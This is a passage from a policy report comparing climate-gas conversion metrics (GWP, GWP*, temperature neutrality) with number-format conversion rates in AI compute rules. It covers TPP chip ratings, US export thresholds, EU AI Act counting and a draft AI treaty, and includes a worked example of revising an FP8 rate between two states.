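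The figures can also fluctuate because they depend on small changes over 20 years. New Zealand's was positive in 2015, but Rogelj and Schleussner found a negative figure for 2016. They also calculated that if the country halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, its GWP* figure would be a credit equal to about 2.5 times its annual carbon dioxide emissions. It could use this credit to offset emissions from its cars and power stations, or perhaps sell it. They concluded that governments should use GWP* only for the world as a whole, where no country's past emissions are compared with another's.

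Cain, Shine and colleagues replied that a measure only describes warming, and that governments remain free to decide who should do what about it. The formula does not make zero the right target for every country. They also accused their critics of a double standard. Critics expect countries to undo the warming from past methane by cutting emissions, but nobody expects countries to undo the warming from past carbon dioxide by removing it from the air, although both would cool the planet. They added that anyone concerned that Australians emit a lot of methane can publish the tonnes of methane per person.

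Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different stages. The formula calculates temperature effects correctly. Its use becomes unfair when a government applies it to its own past emissions and then adopts "zero" as its fair share, which is the most obvious way to use it.

Several of the opponents, including Cain, Rogelj and Schleussner, later agreed on a proposal in *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022). They want each target to state separately how much comes from each kind of gas. Anyone can then apply whichever measure they prefer, much as they can with New Zealand's separate target for methane.

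### "Temperature neutrality" in national policy

Governments have taken up the idea under other names. New Zealand based its weaker 2050 methane target on "no additional warming". In December 2024, Ireland's independent Climate Change Advisory Council proposed carbon budgets for 2031 to 2040. Irish law aims for a climate-neutral economy. According to a policy brief from University College Cork, the Council interpreted this as temperature neutrality, meaning that Ireland's contribution to warming stops rising. The Council used a climate model instead of the GWP* formula, but the country's existing warming is the reference in both.

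In August 2025, Duffy, Doedens and colleagues published *National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy*, which modelled Ireland's future warming under business as usual, temperature neutrality, separate targets for each gas and net zero for all gases. Temperature neutrality gave the worst result apart from business as usual, according to the University of Galway's *Ireland's proposed climate targets risk locking in global hunger*. Duffy told The Irish Times in *Climate scientists criticise Ireland over new 'temperature neutrality' proposal* (2025) that if every country adopted such a target, the world would seriously jeopardise even the 2 °C goal.

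The journal then published a comment by Wheatley, who defended the Irish approach. He argued that Ireland's share of the EU's warming matters more than its share of emissions, and pointed out that Ireland would cut methane by 41 per cent under temperature neutrality, compared with 24 per cent for the EU in a scenario that reaches net zero. In *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*, published in the same journal, Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026) compared emissions per person. In 2050 an Irish person would still account for 67.5 kilograms of methane a year from farming and land use, compared with 12.2 kilograms for a person elsewhere in the EU.

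Their reply raises two further objections that matter for any treaty. First, the emissions level consistent with temperature neutrality changes over time. As other countries cut their methane and its concentration falls, each remaining tonne traps more heat, so steady Irish emissions would cause more warming. In the scenario Duffy and colleagues used, Ireland's contribution starts rising again as early as 2056. Second, a national target of this kind assumes that everyone else makes deep cuts. If more states choose temperature neutrality, fewer are left to make those cuts, and each remaining state has a stronger reason to switch too. Duffy and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument and do not estimate how many states would follow.

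Ireland also can't abandon the common measure on its own. EU law requires it to cut the emissions under its national limit by 42 per cent between 2005 and 2030, measured with the 100-year GWP. Missing EU targets could cost Ireland up to €26 billion, according to an estimate by its fiscal and climate advisers that Duffy and colleagues cite. A domestic target in a different measure could lead Irish farmers to think they have done enough when, by the EU's count, they have not.

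The Irish Times' *Delays in updating climate policies eating into diminishing time for action* (2026) reported that the government had still not approved the Council's budgets by January 2026. The national climate plan was still unpublished in late October. The coalition planned to deny the opposition's claim that it had lowered its ambitions, according to The Irish Times' *Climate Action Plan to be published in November after 11-month delay* (2026).

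Three researchers at ETH Zurich reached a similar view in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026). They argued that net-zero carbon dioxide is not enough to keep peak warming well below 2 °C without stringent cuts in methane. Such cuts would go well beyond the 0.3 per cent a year that stops additional warming from methane.

### The same target in a different measure

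The IPCC experts' main warning in 2023 was that if a government keeps the number in an existing target but changes the measure, it changes the climate result, perhaps without meaning to.

The difference between the measures is clearest for net zero. Under the 100-year GWP, a country that emits 0.9 million tonnes of methane a year, down from 1 million 20 years ago, is counted as emitting the equivalent of 25.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It reaches net zero only if it removes that much carbon dioxide every year. Under GWP*, the same methane counts as −4.8 million tonnes, so the country can emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and still count as net zero, a difference of 30 million tonnes a year. The experts said that global net zero under the 100-year GWP leads to slowly falling temperatures, provided that carbon dioxide emissions fall faster than methane emissions, while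 net zero under GWP* leads to roughly stable temperatures.

A government could avoid this by changing the target together with the measure. In the example, a GWP* target of −30 million tonnes would require the same effort as the old net-zero target. But the government would have to persuade voters and other countries that −30 million tonnes is no stricter than zero was.

Percentage targets are also hard to carry over to a new measure, even if the government restates its baseline. The invented country from the discussion of the Paris Agreement cut its carbon dioxide by 38 per cent and its methane from 1 million tonnes to 0.9 million between 2005 and 2035. The table shows its emissions in both years under each measure, in million tonnes, with nitrous oxide always converted at its 2013 GWP.

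| Measure for methane | 2005 | 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP, 100 years | 106.1 | 75.0 | −29% |
| GWP, 20 years | 162.1 | 125.4 | −23% |
| GTP, 100 years | 82.1 | 53.4 | −35% |
| GWP*, if methane in 1985 was 1 million tonnes | 86.1 | 49.0 | −43% |
| GWP*, if methane in 1985 was 0.7 million tonnes | 122.1 | 49.0 | −60% |

Moving from the 1995 to the 2013 values changed this country's cut by 1.2 percentage points once both years were restated, whereas switching to a new measure changes it by 6 to 31 points. The last two rows are based on a straight-line fall in methane from 2005 to 2035. GWP* also requires older data. To restate a 2005 baseline, the country needs its methane emissions from 1985, and for a 1990 baseline it needs those from 1970, before any of today's reporting rules existed.

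### Why GWP has lasted

When the IPCC introduced GWP in 1990, it said that there was no generally accepted method for comparing greenhouse gases and that it had adopted a simple one to illustrate the difficulties. It offered time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion, without giving any of them special significance, and governments settled on 100 years.

The IPCC kept the 100-year GWP in its 2022 report on cutting emissions partly because most of the studies it reviewed, and the Paris rules, already used it. Governments take their values from the IPCC, so each side's choice now supports the other's. The IPCC's experts conceded that it is very difficult to change the measure fundamentally, because studies often publish only totals in CO2 equivalent and not the amounts of each gas.

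A better reason to keep the 100-year GWP is that, in models that limit warming to 2 °C or less, policies based on it cost within a few per cent of the cheapest possible path. Dynamic GTP could save a few per cent, but only if firms could foresee and react to its rapidly changing values. The experts said that GWP performs this well "even if only accidentally so".

One explanation is that dynamic GTP and the 100-year GWP give methane values of the same order of magnitude for the next few decades. Another is that much methane is cheap to avoid, while some, especially from livestock, can hardly be avoided at any price. At a carbon price of 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, sealing a gas leak for 300 dollars per tonne of methane pays whether methane counts as 14, 28 or 67 times carbon dioxide. A change in farming practice that costs 20,000 dollars per tonne of methane doesn't pay at any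 of these values. The choice among them affects only projects that cost between 1,400 and 6,700 dollars per tonne of methane.

The experts added that although the 100-year GWP is cheaper globally, it may well be more expensive than the 100-year GTP for some countries and industries. Countries with many cattle are the most likely examples, so they have a reason to keep asking for a different measure even if the present one performs well overall.

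## Conversion rates in AI compute rules and draft treaties

US export law already contains an exchange rate between number formats. The Commerce Department decides which AI chips need an export licence partly by a rating called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which gives an operation on 16-bit numbers twice the weight of one on 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 also uses TPP to rate chips, but it uses different weights to count the computation in a training run.

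### The TPP formula

Scher and colleagues write the rating as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Most of the arithmetic in training a model consists of these operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of floating-point operations a second (TFLOP/s). The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. The formula excludes the higher "sparse" speeds that chipmakers advertise for data with many zeros, which a chip can skip.

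Nvidia's H100 gets the same rating in both of its main formats, apart from rounding:

- In FP16 it does 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 990 TFLOP/s, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.
- In FP8 it does 1,979 TFLOP/s, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

TPP therefore treats one FP16 operation as equal to two in FP8 or four in FP4. This rate is defined rather than measured, so no scientific report will revise it as the IPCC revises methane's global warming potential. The draft treaty uses the rate in its unit of chip capacity, the H100-equivalent, which is 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a TPP of 15,840.

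### Which chips support which formats

A chip's rating stays the same across formats only if its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Nvidia's newest chips do not follow this pattern. The table uses IFP's chip speeds, and the figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C is based on IFP's comparison of it with the H200.

| Chip | Lowest format | 8-bit TFLOP/s | 4-bit TFLOP/s | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
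|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 8 bits | 296 | – | 2,368 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 bits | about 1,500 | – | about 12,000 | – |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 8 bits | 1,979 | – | 15,832 | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | 4 bits | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4 bits | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The GB300 has extra circuits for 4-bit work, so it can be rated as 2.5 H100-equivalents at 8 bits or 3.8 at 4 bits. The draft treaty gives the TPP formula but no rule for choosing between the two ratings.

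The choice between 8-bit and 4-bit ratings would matter in a treaty between the United States and China. Huawei's 910C, like the H200, has no 4-bit circuits, so in late 2025 China's only access to 4-bit speed was through smuggled Nvidia chips. In its September 2025 roadmap, Huawei promised a 4-bit format in the Ascend 950 series, starting in 2026. If a treaty gave both countries the same allowance in H100-equivalents, the one with more GB300s would want them rated at 8 bits, and the other would want them rated at 4.

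In an earlier report that used TPP alone, IFP estimated the American advantage in newly made computing power in 2026 at 31 times, which falls between its later estimates of 21 times at 8-bit speed and 49 times at 4-bit speed. IFP now considers TPP misleading for comparing chip generations, because it treats speeds in different formats as interchangeable when for many AI tasks they are not.

A chip can also benefit from 4-bit numbers without 4-bit circuits. The H200 can store a model's internal values in FP4 and do the arithmetic in FP8, which halves the traffic between the chip and its memory. That traffic is usually the bottleneck when a trained model generates an answer, so the H200 then gets much the same benefit from FP4 as a newer chip. In training, processing speed is usually the bottleneck, so newer chips' 4-bit circuits could help substantially.

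### How US rules use TPP

The United States has replaced its measure of computer performance before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group concluded that the old measure, composite theoretical performance, had not kept up with changes in computer design. It rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as highly as specialised machines that mattered more for national security. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department also replaced the paragraphs defining which AI chips were controlled with simpler ones, a year after the controls began in October 2022. The United States could make both changes on its own, whereas a new methane value under a climate treaty needs the agreement of nearly every government.

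Three US measures of 2026 contain TPP thresholds. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, is about a quarter below both limits. The GB200 far exceeds the TPP limit.

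The memory test covers something that TPP leaves out. The January rule also limits an exporter's shipments of a product to China to half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States. This limit needs no exchange rate because it compares each product only with itself, so nobody has to decide how many H200s equal one chip from another maker. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the TPP and the other specifications before export.

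The second measure is a 25 per cent tariff on some imported chips. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one set of criteria covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a memory bandwidth test. The H200's TPP falls within that range.

The newest threshold applies to whole data centres. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a linked whole. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. For the GB300, it equals 300 chips at the 8-bit rating or 200 at the 4-bit rating. The public can comment until 19 January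 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues to raise.

TPP suits export control better than it would suit a limit on training. Officials have to decide whether a chip can be shipped before they know which number format its buyer will use, and they can calculate TPP from the chip's specifications alone.

### Thresholds that count operations

Laws that apply to models usually count operations without converting them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. It does not weight operations by bit length, so an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP32 one.

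The United States briefly had a similar threshold. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control.

An unweighted count treats two developers with the same chips differently if they choose different formats. Suppose each uses the same cluster for the same number of days. One trains in FP16 and performs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. The other trains in FP8 at twice the speed and performs 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Both used the same amount of computing power as measured by TPP. If 8-bit operations are nearly as useful as 16-bit ones, the European rule is right to treat the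 second model as larger. If they are only half as useful, the two runs are equal and the rule is too strict on the second.

### The draft treaty's two rates

The 2025 draft has both kinds of rule. It limits training runs by their total operations and limits unmonitored chips by their TPP. Under its definition of FLOP, inspectors would calculate two figures for each run, the number of operations in whatever format the developer used and the equivalent number in FP16, and count the higher one. The draft doesn't explain how to work out the equivalent. The natural reading is to scale by bit length, as TPP does. The weights for a single operation would then be:

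| Format | Weight in the training limit | Weight in the chip rating |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 | 2 |
| FP16 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FP4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The two rules agree down to 16 bits and differ below that. If the draft scaled by bit length alone, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations in FP4 would count as 10²⁴, exactly at the ceiling. The draft takes the higher figure, so the run counts as 4 × 10²⁴ and is illegal. Developers therefore can't gain extra operations by switching to a format shorter than 16 bits. The rule is also easier to apply below 16 bits, because inspectors who have a log of operations don't need to know the format of each one.

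The rule is unclear about how to count a run that mixes number formats. Suppose a run uses 2 × 10²³ operations in FP32 and 6 × 10²³ in FP8. Its FP16 equivalent is 4 × 10²³ plus 3 × 10²³, or 7 × 10²³, and its plain total is 8 × 10²³. The run counts as 8 × 10²³ if inspectors take the higher of these two totals, but as 4 × 10²³ plus 6 × 10²³, or 10²⁴, if they take the higher figure for each operation and then add. The wording fits the whole-run reading better, but an annex would have to settle it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities and that the definitions need more work.

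The chip rating applies to computers outside official monitoring. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, a TPP of 253,440, without declaring them. The drafters chose this number partly so that reaching the training limits on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. They assume that the chips achieve half their rated speed:

days = operations ÷ (16 × speed of one H100-equivalent × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds)

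In FP16 the speed is 990 × 10¹² operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations take about 1,460 days. At a constant TPP, the speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The table also shows the draft's other two thresholds. Runs above 10²² operations need approval, and further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³.

| Format | Days to 10²² | Days to 10²³ | Days to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
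| FP16 | 14.6 | 146 | 1,460 |
| FP8 | 7.3 | 73 | 730 |
| FP4, if the chip supports it | 3.7 | 37 | 365 |

The drafters' published figures, 7.3 days and two years, are for FP8. MIRI considers a two-year run unprecedentedly long and thinks inspectors might detect it. With 4-bit chips the run would take about a year, which is less reassuring. The ceiling on further training (the middle column) may be the greater weakness, because many capable models are already public. With 4-bit chips, an owner below the declaration limit could reach that ceiling in about five weeks.

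Sixteen actual H100s can't reach the FP4 figures, because they have no 4-bit circuits. Newer chips could come close to those figures or beat them, depending on how the treaty rates the chips. At the GB300's 8-bit rating of 40,000, six chips fit under the limit, and they would perform 10²⁴ FP4 operations in about 257 days. At its 4-bit rating of 60,000, only four fit, and they would need 386 days.

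The limit of 16 is itself a judgement. A version of the treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limit, and a note to its Article II says this is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe.

The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. A developer close to the training limit would prefer FP16, because an operation in a shorter format counts the same toward the limit and may contribute slightly less to the model. A developer with few chips would prefer FP8 or FP4, which allow more operations for the same TPP.

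### What a correct rate could mean

There are at least four things that a conversion rate could measure, and they give different answers.

A conversion rate between number formats could reflect the silicon that an operation needs. The circuitry for multiplying two binary numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a multiplier for numbers half as long needs far less than half the circuitry. Memory and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. A rate based on the multiplier alone would therefore value short formats lower than Total Processing Performance (TPP) does, while a rate based on storing and moving the numbers would roughly agree with TPP, which also scales with bit length.

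A rate based on energy also depends on the chip. IFP lists the maximum power and the speed of several eight-chip servers, from which one can calculate the energy per operation at full speed:

| Server | Maximum power | Joules per trillion operations, FP8 | Joules per trillion operations, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 10.2 kW | 0.64 | – |
| B200 | 14.3 kW | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B300 | 15.1 kW | 0.42 | 0.14 |

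An FP4 operation uses half as much energy as an FP8 one on the B200 and a third as much on the B300. These are upper limits from specifications, since servers rarely draw their maximum power or reach their top speed. By these figures, a treaty that fixed the conversion rate at one half would have matched the B200 but not its successor.

On paper, speed gives the same ratios as energy, but the gains in practice are smaller, as the FP8 recipe described earlier showed. A rate based on measured speed would require testing each chip with each kind of model.

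The quality of the finished model matters most for a treaty that limits training to keep AI from becoming dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, so they used operations as a proxy. On this view, an FP4 operation should be weighted by how much it contributes to the model.

### How much a 4-bit operation contributes

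Rounding hurts training mainly when its errors accumulate. A model learns by making a prediction, measuring how far off it was, and working backwards to calculate how each of its internal values should change. Random rounding errors in that backward step largely cancel out over a long run, but errors that consistently lean in one direction add up. Much of the recent work on 4-bit training has gone into removing this bias.

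*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes training a model with 12 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed close to that of an FP8 version, though a small gap opened late in training. Switching to a 16-bit format for the final phase narrowed the gap.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* compared 4-bit recipes with training in BF16, a common 16-bit format, on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and runs of up to 1 trillion tokens. With the best recipe, the final loss was less than 0.81 per cent above BF16 for the larger model and less than 1.2 per cent above for the smaller one. Nvidia's 2025 recipe did worse by 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points respectively. The biggest single improvement came from a better way to remove bias in the backward pass.

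A loss gap can be turned into a rough exchange rate. If doubling the operations in a run lowers its loss by 3.5 per cent, the larger model would need about 17 per cent more 4-bit operations to match the loss from 16-bit training, so each would be worth about 0.85 of a 16-bit operation. The figure for the smaller model is 0.79. If doubling lowers the loss by only 2 per cent, the two values fall to 0.76 and 0.66. All four values are closer to the draft's weight of 1 for training runs than to TPP's 0.25. The draft's rule looks slightly strict on 4-bit training, while TPP considerably undervalues 4-bit capacity, at least if chips reach their rated speeds. TPP treats four FP4 operations as one FP16 operation, but they would do the work of about 2.6 to 3.4.

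The rate also depends on the recipe. Under the same 3.5 per cent assumption and on the same chips, a 4-bit operation in the larger model was worth about 0.80 with the 2025 recipe and 0.85 with the 2026 recipe. A government that set the rate from published research would have had to revise it within about a year.

The best recipe in these experiments keeps the last 15 per cent of the model's layers in BF16 and puts the rest in the 4-bit format. When the researchers put every layer of the smaller model into the 4-bit format, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. If all layers need similar amounts of arithmetic, a run with the mixed recipe takes 0.85 ÷ 4 + 0.15, or about 36 per cent, of the time it would take in BF16 on chips with a constant TPP. The 16 H100-equivalents would then need about 530 days rather than 365 to reach 10²⁴ operations, still 200 days fewer than in FP8.

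Short tests are a poor guide to the rate. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. To make its own estimate, an inspectorate would have to pay for long training runs, possibly close to the sizes that the treaty restricts. It could not simply rely on developers either, because Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit from 4-bit training, developed the 2025 recipe and its researchers helped write the 2026 comparison.

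There is less evidence from the largest models. According to IFP, developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats as of December 2025. OpenAI used FP4 in training its openly released GPT-OSS model, but mixed in longer formats in a way that required the chips' 8-bit circuits, so it lost the extra speed. New formats have taken three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI figures cited by IFP.

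Progress in training methods is a larger source of error in a limit on operations than the exchange rate. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, the fourfold difference between TPP's weights for FP16 and FP4 equals about 15 months of progress. The draft tries to slow that progress by restricting research, but if the treaty took two years to negotiate, training methods would improve enough in that time to cause a larger error than any choice of number format could.

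### Who may change the definitions

The draft would give the United States and China, which own most of the chips, most of the power to change the rate. The Coalition Technical Body would administer the treaty, and its Director-General would propose changes to technical definitions. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body, and either country could veto the Council's decisions. The Council would also appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall them. Other countries could recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject.

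This differs from the climate treaties. Under Kyoto, governments could adopt a value only after the IPCC, a scientific body that no pair of countries controls, had accepted it. Nearly all the Parties also had a say in the decision, whereas most members of the AI treaty would have to use a rate they could not block.

The draft is less clear on the procedure. Article III lets the technical body propose new definitions. Under Article XIV, that body "may change" them, subject to the Council's veto. The same article requires the Council's consensus for amendments to the main text, which contains the definition of FLOP. The Council has two members, the United States and China, and either can stop a change under any of these readings. The readings differ in what happens if a member does nothing. Under a veto, a new rate takes effect unless one of them objects, whereas under consensus the old rate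 stays until both agree, as it does for GWPs under the Paris Agreement.

If delay would pose a security risk, Article III allows the Director-General to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that owners must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes last for 30 days unless the Council approves them. The list doesn't include definitions, so it isn't clear that the Director-General could change the conversion rate alone. If 4-bit training worked better than expected, the Director-General could still lower a threshold, for example by cutting the limit on undeclared chips from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, a figure that the drafters mention as a possible revision. At a constant TPP, this would return the time for a pure FP4 run to 730 days. But either country could let the change lapse after 30 days, while the run it was meant to stop could take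 a year or more.

The draft also has no equivalent of Kyoto's rule that a revised value applies only to targets adopted after the revision. Neither Article III nor Article XIV covers a training run that inspectors approved under the old definition but that would exceed the limit under the new one.

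## Revising a compute conversion rate under the climate rules, a worked example

In this hypothetical example, two states, A and B, sign a treaty that caps each state's yearly training compute at its base-year level. Inspectors count in FP16-equivalents, where an FP16 operation counts as 1 and an FP8 operation counts as 0.5, the weight TPP implies. A unit is 10²⁵ operations.

In the base year, A runs 6 units in FP16 and 8 in FP8, which comes to 6 + 8 × 0.5, or 10. B runs 10 units, all in FP16. A few years later, B has changed nothing, but A has moved most of its training to FP8 and runs 2 units in FP16 and 16 in FP8, which still comes to 10. If A's chips do FP8 work twice as fast as FP16 work, A uses the same chips for the same number of hours as before.

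Then researchers conclude that an FP8 operation does 0.8 of the work of an FP16 one, and the treaty's technical body raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The transition rule determines whether A is now breaking the treaty. B's total stays at 10 under every rule, because it uses no FP8.

| Rule | A's cap | A's counted compute | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto's freeze | 10 | 10 | Complies until the next period |
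| New rate, old cap | 10 | 14.8 | 48% over |
| Restated baseline | 12.4 | 14.8 | 19% over |
| Two tables | 10, then 12.4 | 10, then 14.8 | Complies, then 19% over |
| Separate limits | 6 in FP16, 8 in FP8 | 2 in FP16, 16 in FP8 | FP8 use is twice the limit |
| Paris-style reporting | 12.4 | 14.8 | Reports a miss, pays nothing |

### Keeping the old rate until the next period

Under a rule like Kyoto's Article 5.3, the new rate would apply only to caps that the two states adopt after the revision. A therefore complies with its existing cap, and no one has to recalculate anything.

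In the meantime, both states can gain from the old rate by moving training to FP8. One unit of allowance covers one unit of FP16 operations or two of FP8, but by the new estimate two units of FP8 are equivalent to 1.6 units of FP16. If A and B both moved all their training to FP8, each would run 20 units that still counted as 10. Measured with the new values, their combined training would rise from 22.4 to 32, or by 43 per cent, without either state breaching its limit. Kyoto's frozen methane value was wrong by much less (21 against 25), and no country could turn its carbon dioxide into methane to exploit the gap.

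The freeze also makes the choice of the next base year more important. If the negotiators keep the original year and restate it, B's cap stays at 10, and if B had switched entirely to FP8, it would have to cut its training from 16 to 10. If they take a recent year instead, as the EU did for its limits from 2021, both states start from 16 and keep everything they gained from the outdated rate. Each state would expect this and so have a reason to run as much FP8 as possible before the next base year. A freeze of a year or two would limit the damage, but Kyoto's first set of values lasted from 1997 to 2012.

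### Counting with the new rate against the old cap

If the technical body changes the rate but not the caps, A's total becomes 2 + 16 × 0.8, or 14.8, against a cap of 10. To meet the cap, A would have to cut its FP8 training from 16 units to 10. Even repeating its base-year training would put A over the cap, at 6 + 8 × 0.8, or 12.4. The rate change adds the equivalent of 48 per cent of A's cap to its total, whereas the same mistake would have added the equivalent of about 3 per cent of New Zealand's yearly allowance.

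The old cap is right in one case, where developers really did get only 0.5 of an FP16 operation's work out of an FP8 operation in the base year and have since learned to get 0.8. A's training was then worth 10 in the base year and is worth 14.8 now, so the 48 per cent increase is real. If instead FP8 was always worth 0.8 and researchers have only now measured it properly, A's base-year training was worth 12.4 all along.

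A GWP revision raises the same question, but the amounts involved are small, whereas with compute the answer determines whether A is 19 or 48 per cent over. Both causes are plausible. Nvidia's researchers measurably improved their 4-bit recipe between 2025 and 2026, so part of any revision would reflect better practice.

Inspectors could separate the two causes if they knew which methods each state had used in the base year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them such a record, because it obliges states to hand over all training code before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If A's base-year recipes were worth 0.65 per FP8 operation, its base year would come to 11.2 and its present training would be 32 per cent over.

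### Restating the baseline

With both years converted at the new rate, A has 14.8 units against 12.4, an excess of 2.4 units or 19 per cent. This is the mix effect, which was half a percentage point for New Zealand.

The difference comes from a larger revision combined with a larger shift in shares. The FP8 rate rose by 60 per cent, whereas the 2001 report raised methane's value by 9.5 per cent. FP8's share of A's total rose from 40 to 80 per cent, while methane's share of New Zealand's emissions fell by a few points. The revision therefore raises A's base-year total by 24 per cent (0.4 × 60) and its later total by 48 per cent (0.8 × 60), so the ratio of the later total to the base-year total rises by a factor of 1.19 (1.48 ÷ 1.24).

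To comply, A has to cut 3 of its 16 units of FP8 or return to the base-year mix on the same chips. A can fairly object that it followed the rules as they stood, and B that A's models now get 19 per cent more training than the treaty was meant to allow, while B's get no more. Restating settles the size of the excess, but the two states still have to negotiate over it. Governments hardly needed to negotiate when they restated their emissions.

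### Publishing the next cap in advance

The EU avoided a dispute over timing by publishing its national limits in both sets of values. In this example, the first table would use the old rate and give A and B 10 each, and the second would use the new rate and give A 12.4 and B 10. The second table replaces the first when the technical body adopts the new rate.

The Commission knew in 2013 what the new values would be. Negotiators of a compute treaty probably would not know new rates in advance, but they could publish a formula instead of a table. If w is the FP8 rate, A's cap is 6 + 8w and its present training counts as 2 + 16w.

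| FP8 rate | A's cap | A's present training | Excess | FP8 units A could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – | 16.0 |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 7% | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 14% | 13.7 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 19% | 13.0 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 29% | 12.0 |

The last column assumes that A keeps its 2 units of FP16. A can see from the start how much FP8 it would give up at each rate. The technical body could apply the rates one row per year, so that A gives up 1.3 units of FP8 in the first year, about 1 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

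Advance notice of a new rate gives countries time to exploit the old one. The EU did not face this problem, because a country gains very little by releasing extra methane just before a revision. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, responded in the Federal Register to companies that had asked for longer notice of new chip rules. It agreed that longer delays help companies comply, but argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment and components. A could similarly use the last year at the old rate to run 20 units of FP8, which count as 10 but are worth 16, and keep the resulting models permanently.

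A training run that spans the switch needs its own rule. The Clean Development Mechanism dated each emission reduction by when it happened, regardless of when it was claimed. Under the same rule, if a run of 16 FP8 units is half finished on the day of the switch, the first 8 units convert at the old rate of 0.5 and the other 8 at the new rate of 0.8, for a total of 10.4. This requires logs that record dates and formats, and it stops A from locking in the old rate by registering a large run early.

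### Separate limits for each format

New Zealand has a separate target for methane, so it needs no exchange rate between methane and other gases to meet that target. A compute treaty could likewise set separate limits for FP16 and FP8. For example, party A could be allowed 6 units in FP16 and 8 in FP8, and party B could be allowed 10 in FP16 and none in FP8. Raising the FP8 conversion rate would not change these limits, because they don't depend on it.

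A would be in breach before any revision, since it runs twice its FP8 limit. B would be even worse off, because it used no FP8 in the base year and so could never adopt the format, although each FP16 operation takes it twice the chip time. If neither state had used FP4, the treaty would have to ban it or leave it unlimited. A country can set separate targets for cattle and power stations because they are separate sources, but a developer chooses a format for every part of a run and changes it when a better recipe comes along. Limits of this kind would hold both states to the formats they used in whichever year the negotiators picked. Some supporters of a halt might welcome that, but it is a poor way to share compute between two rivals.

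### Paris-style reporting

In a Paris-style agreement, each state would set its own target, specify the rate it had used, and report using a common rate. State A would report 14.8 against a restated target of 12.4, explain the switch to FP8, and face no penalty.

If A's target were just "10 FP16-equivalents", with no base year or mix of formats, A could choose how to restate it. With the base-year mix, the target becomes 12.4 and A misses it. With A's present mix, it becomes 14.8 and A meets it exactly. A would prefer to use its present mix, and without a rule agreed in advance, nobody could call that choice wrong.

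Companies that want to compare how they use their computers could accept this, but it would work badly for a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe. A country that overshoots its climate target can cut more the next year, and the EU adds 8 per cent interest to the excess. Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". On that view, a treaty has already failed if the other parties learn of an excess two years later from the offender's own report.

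### Unused allowances

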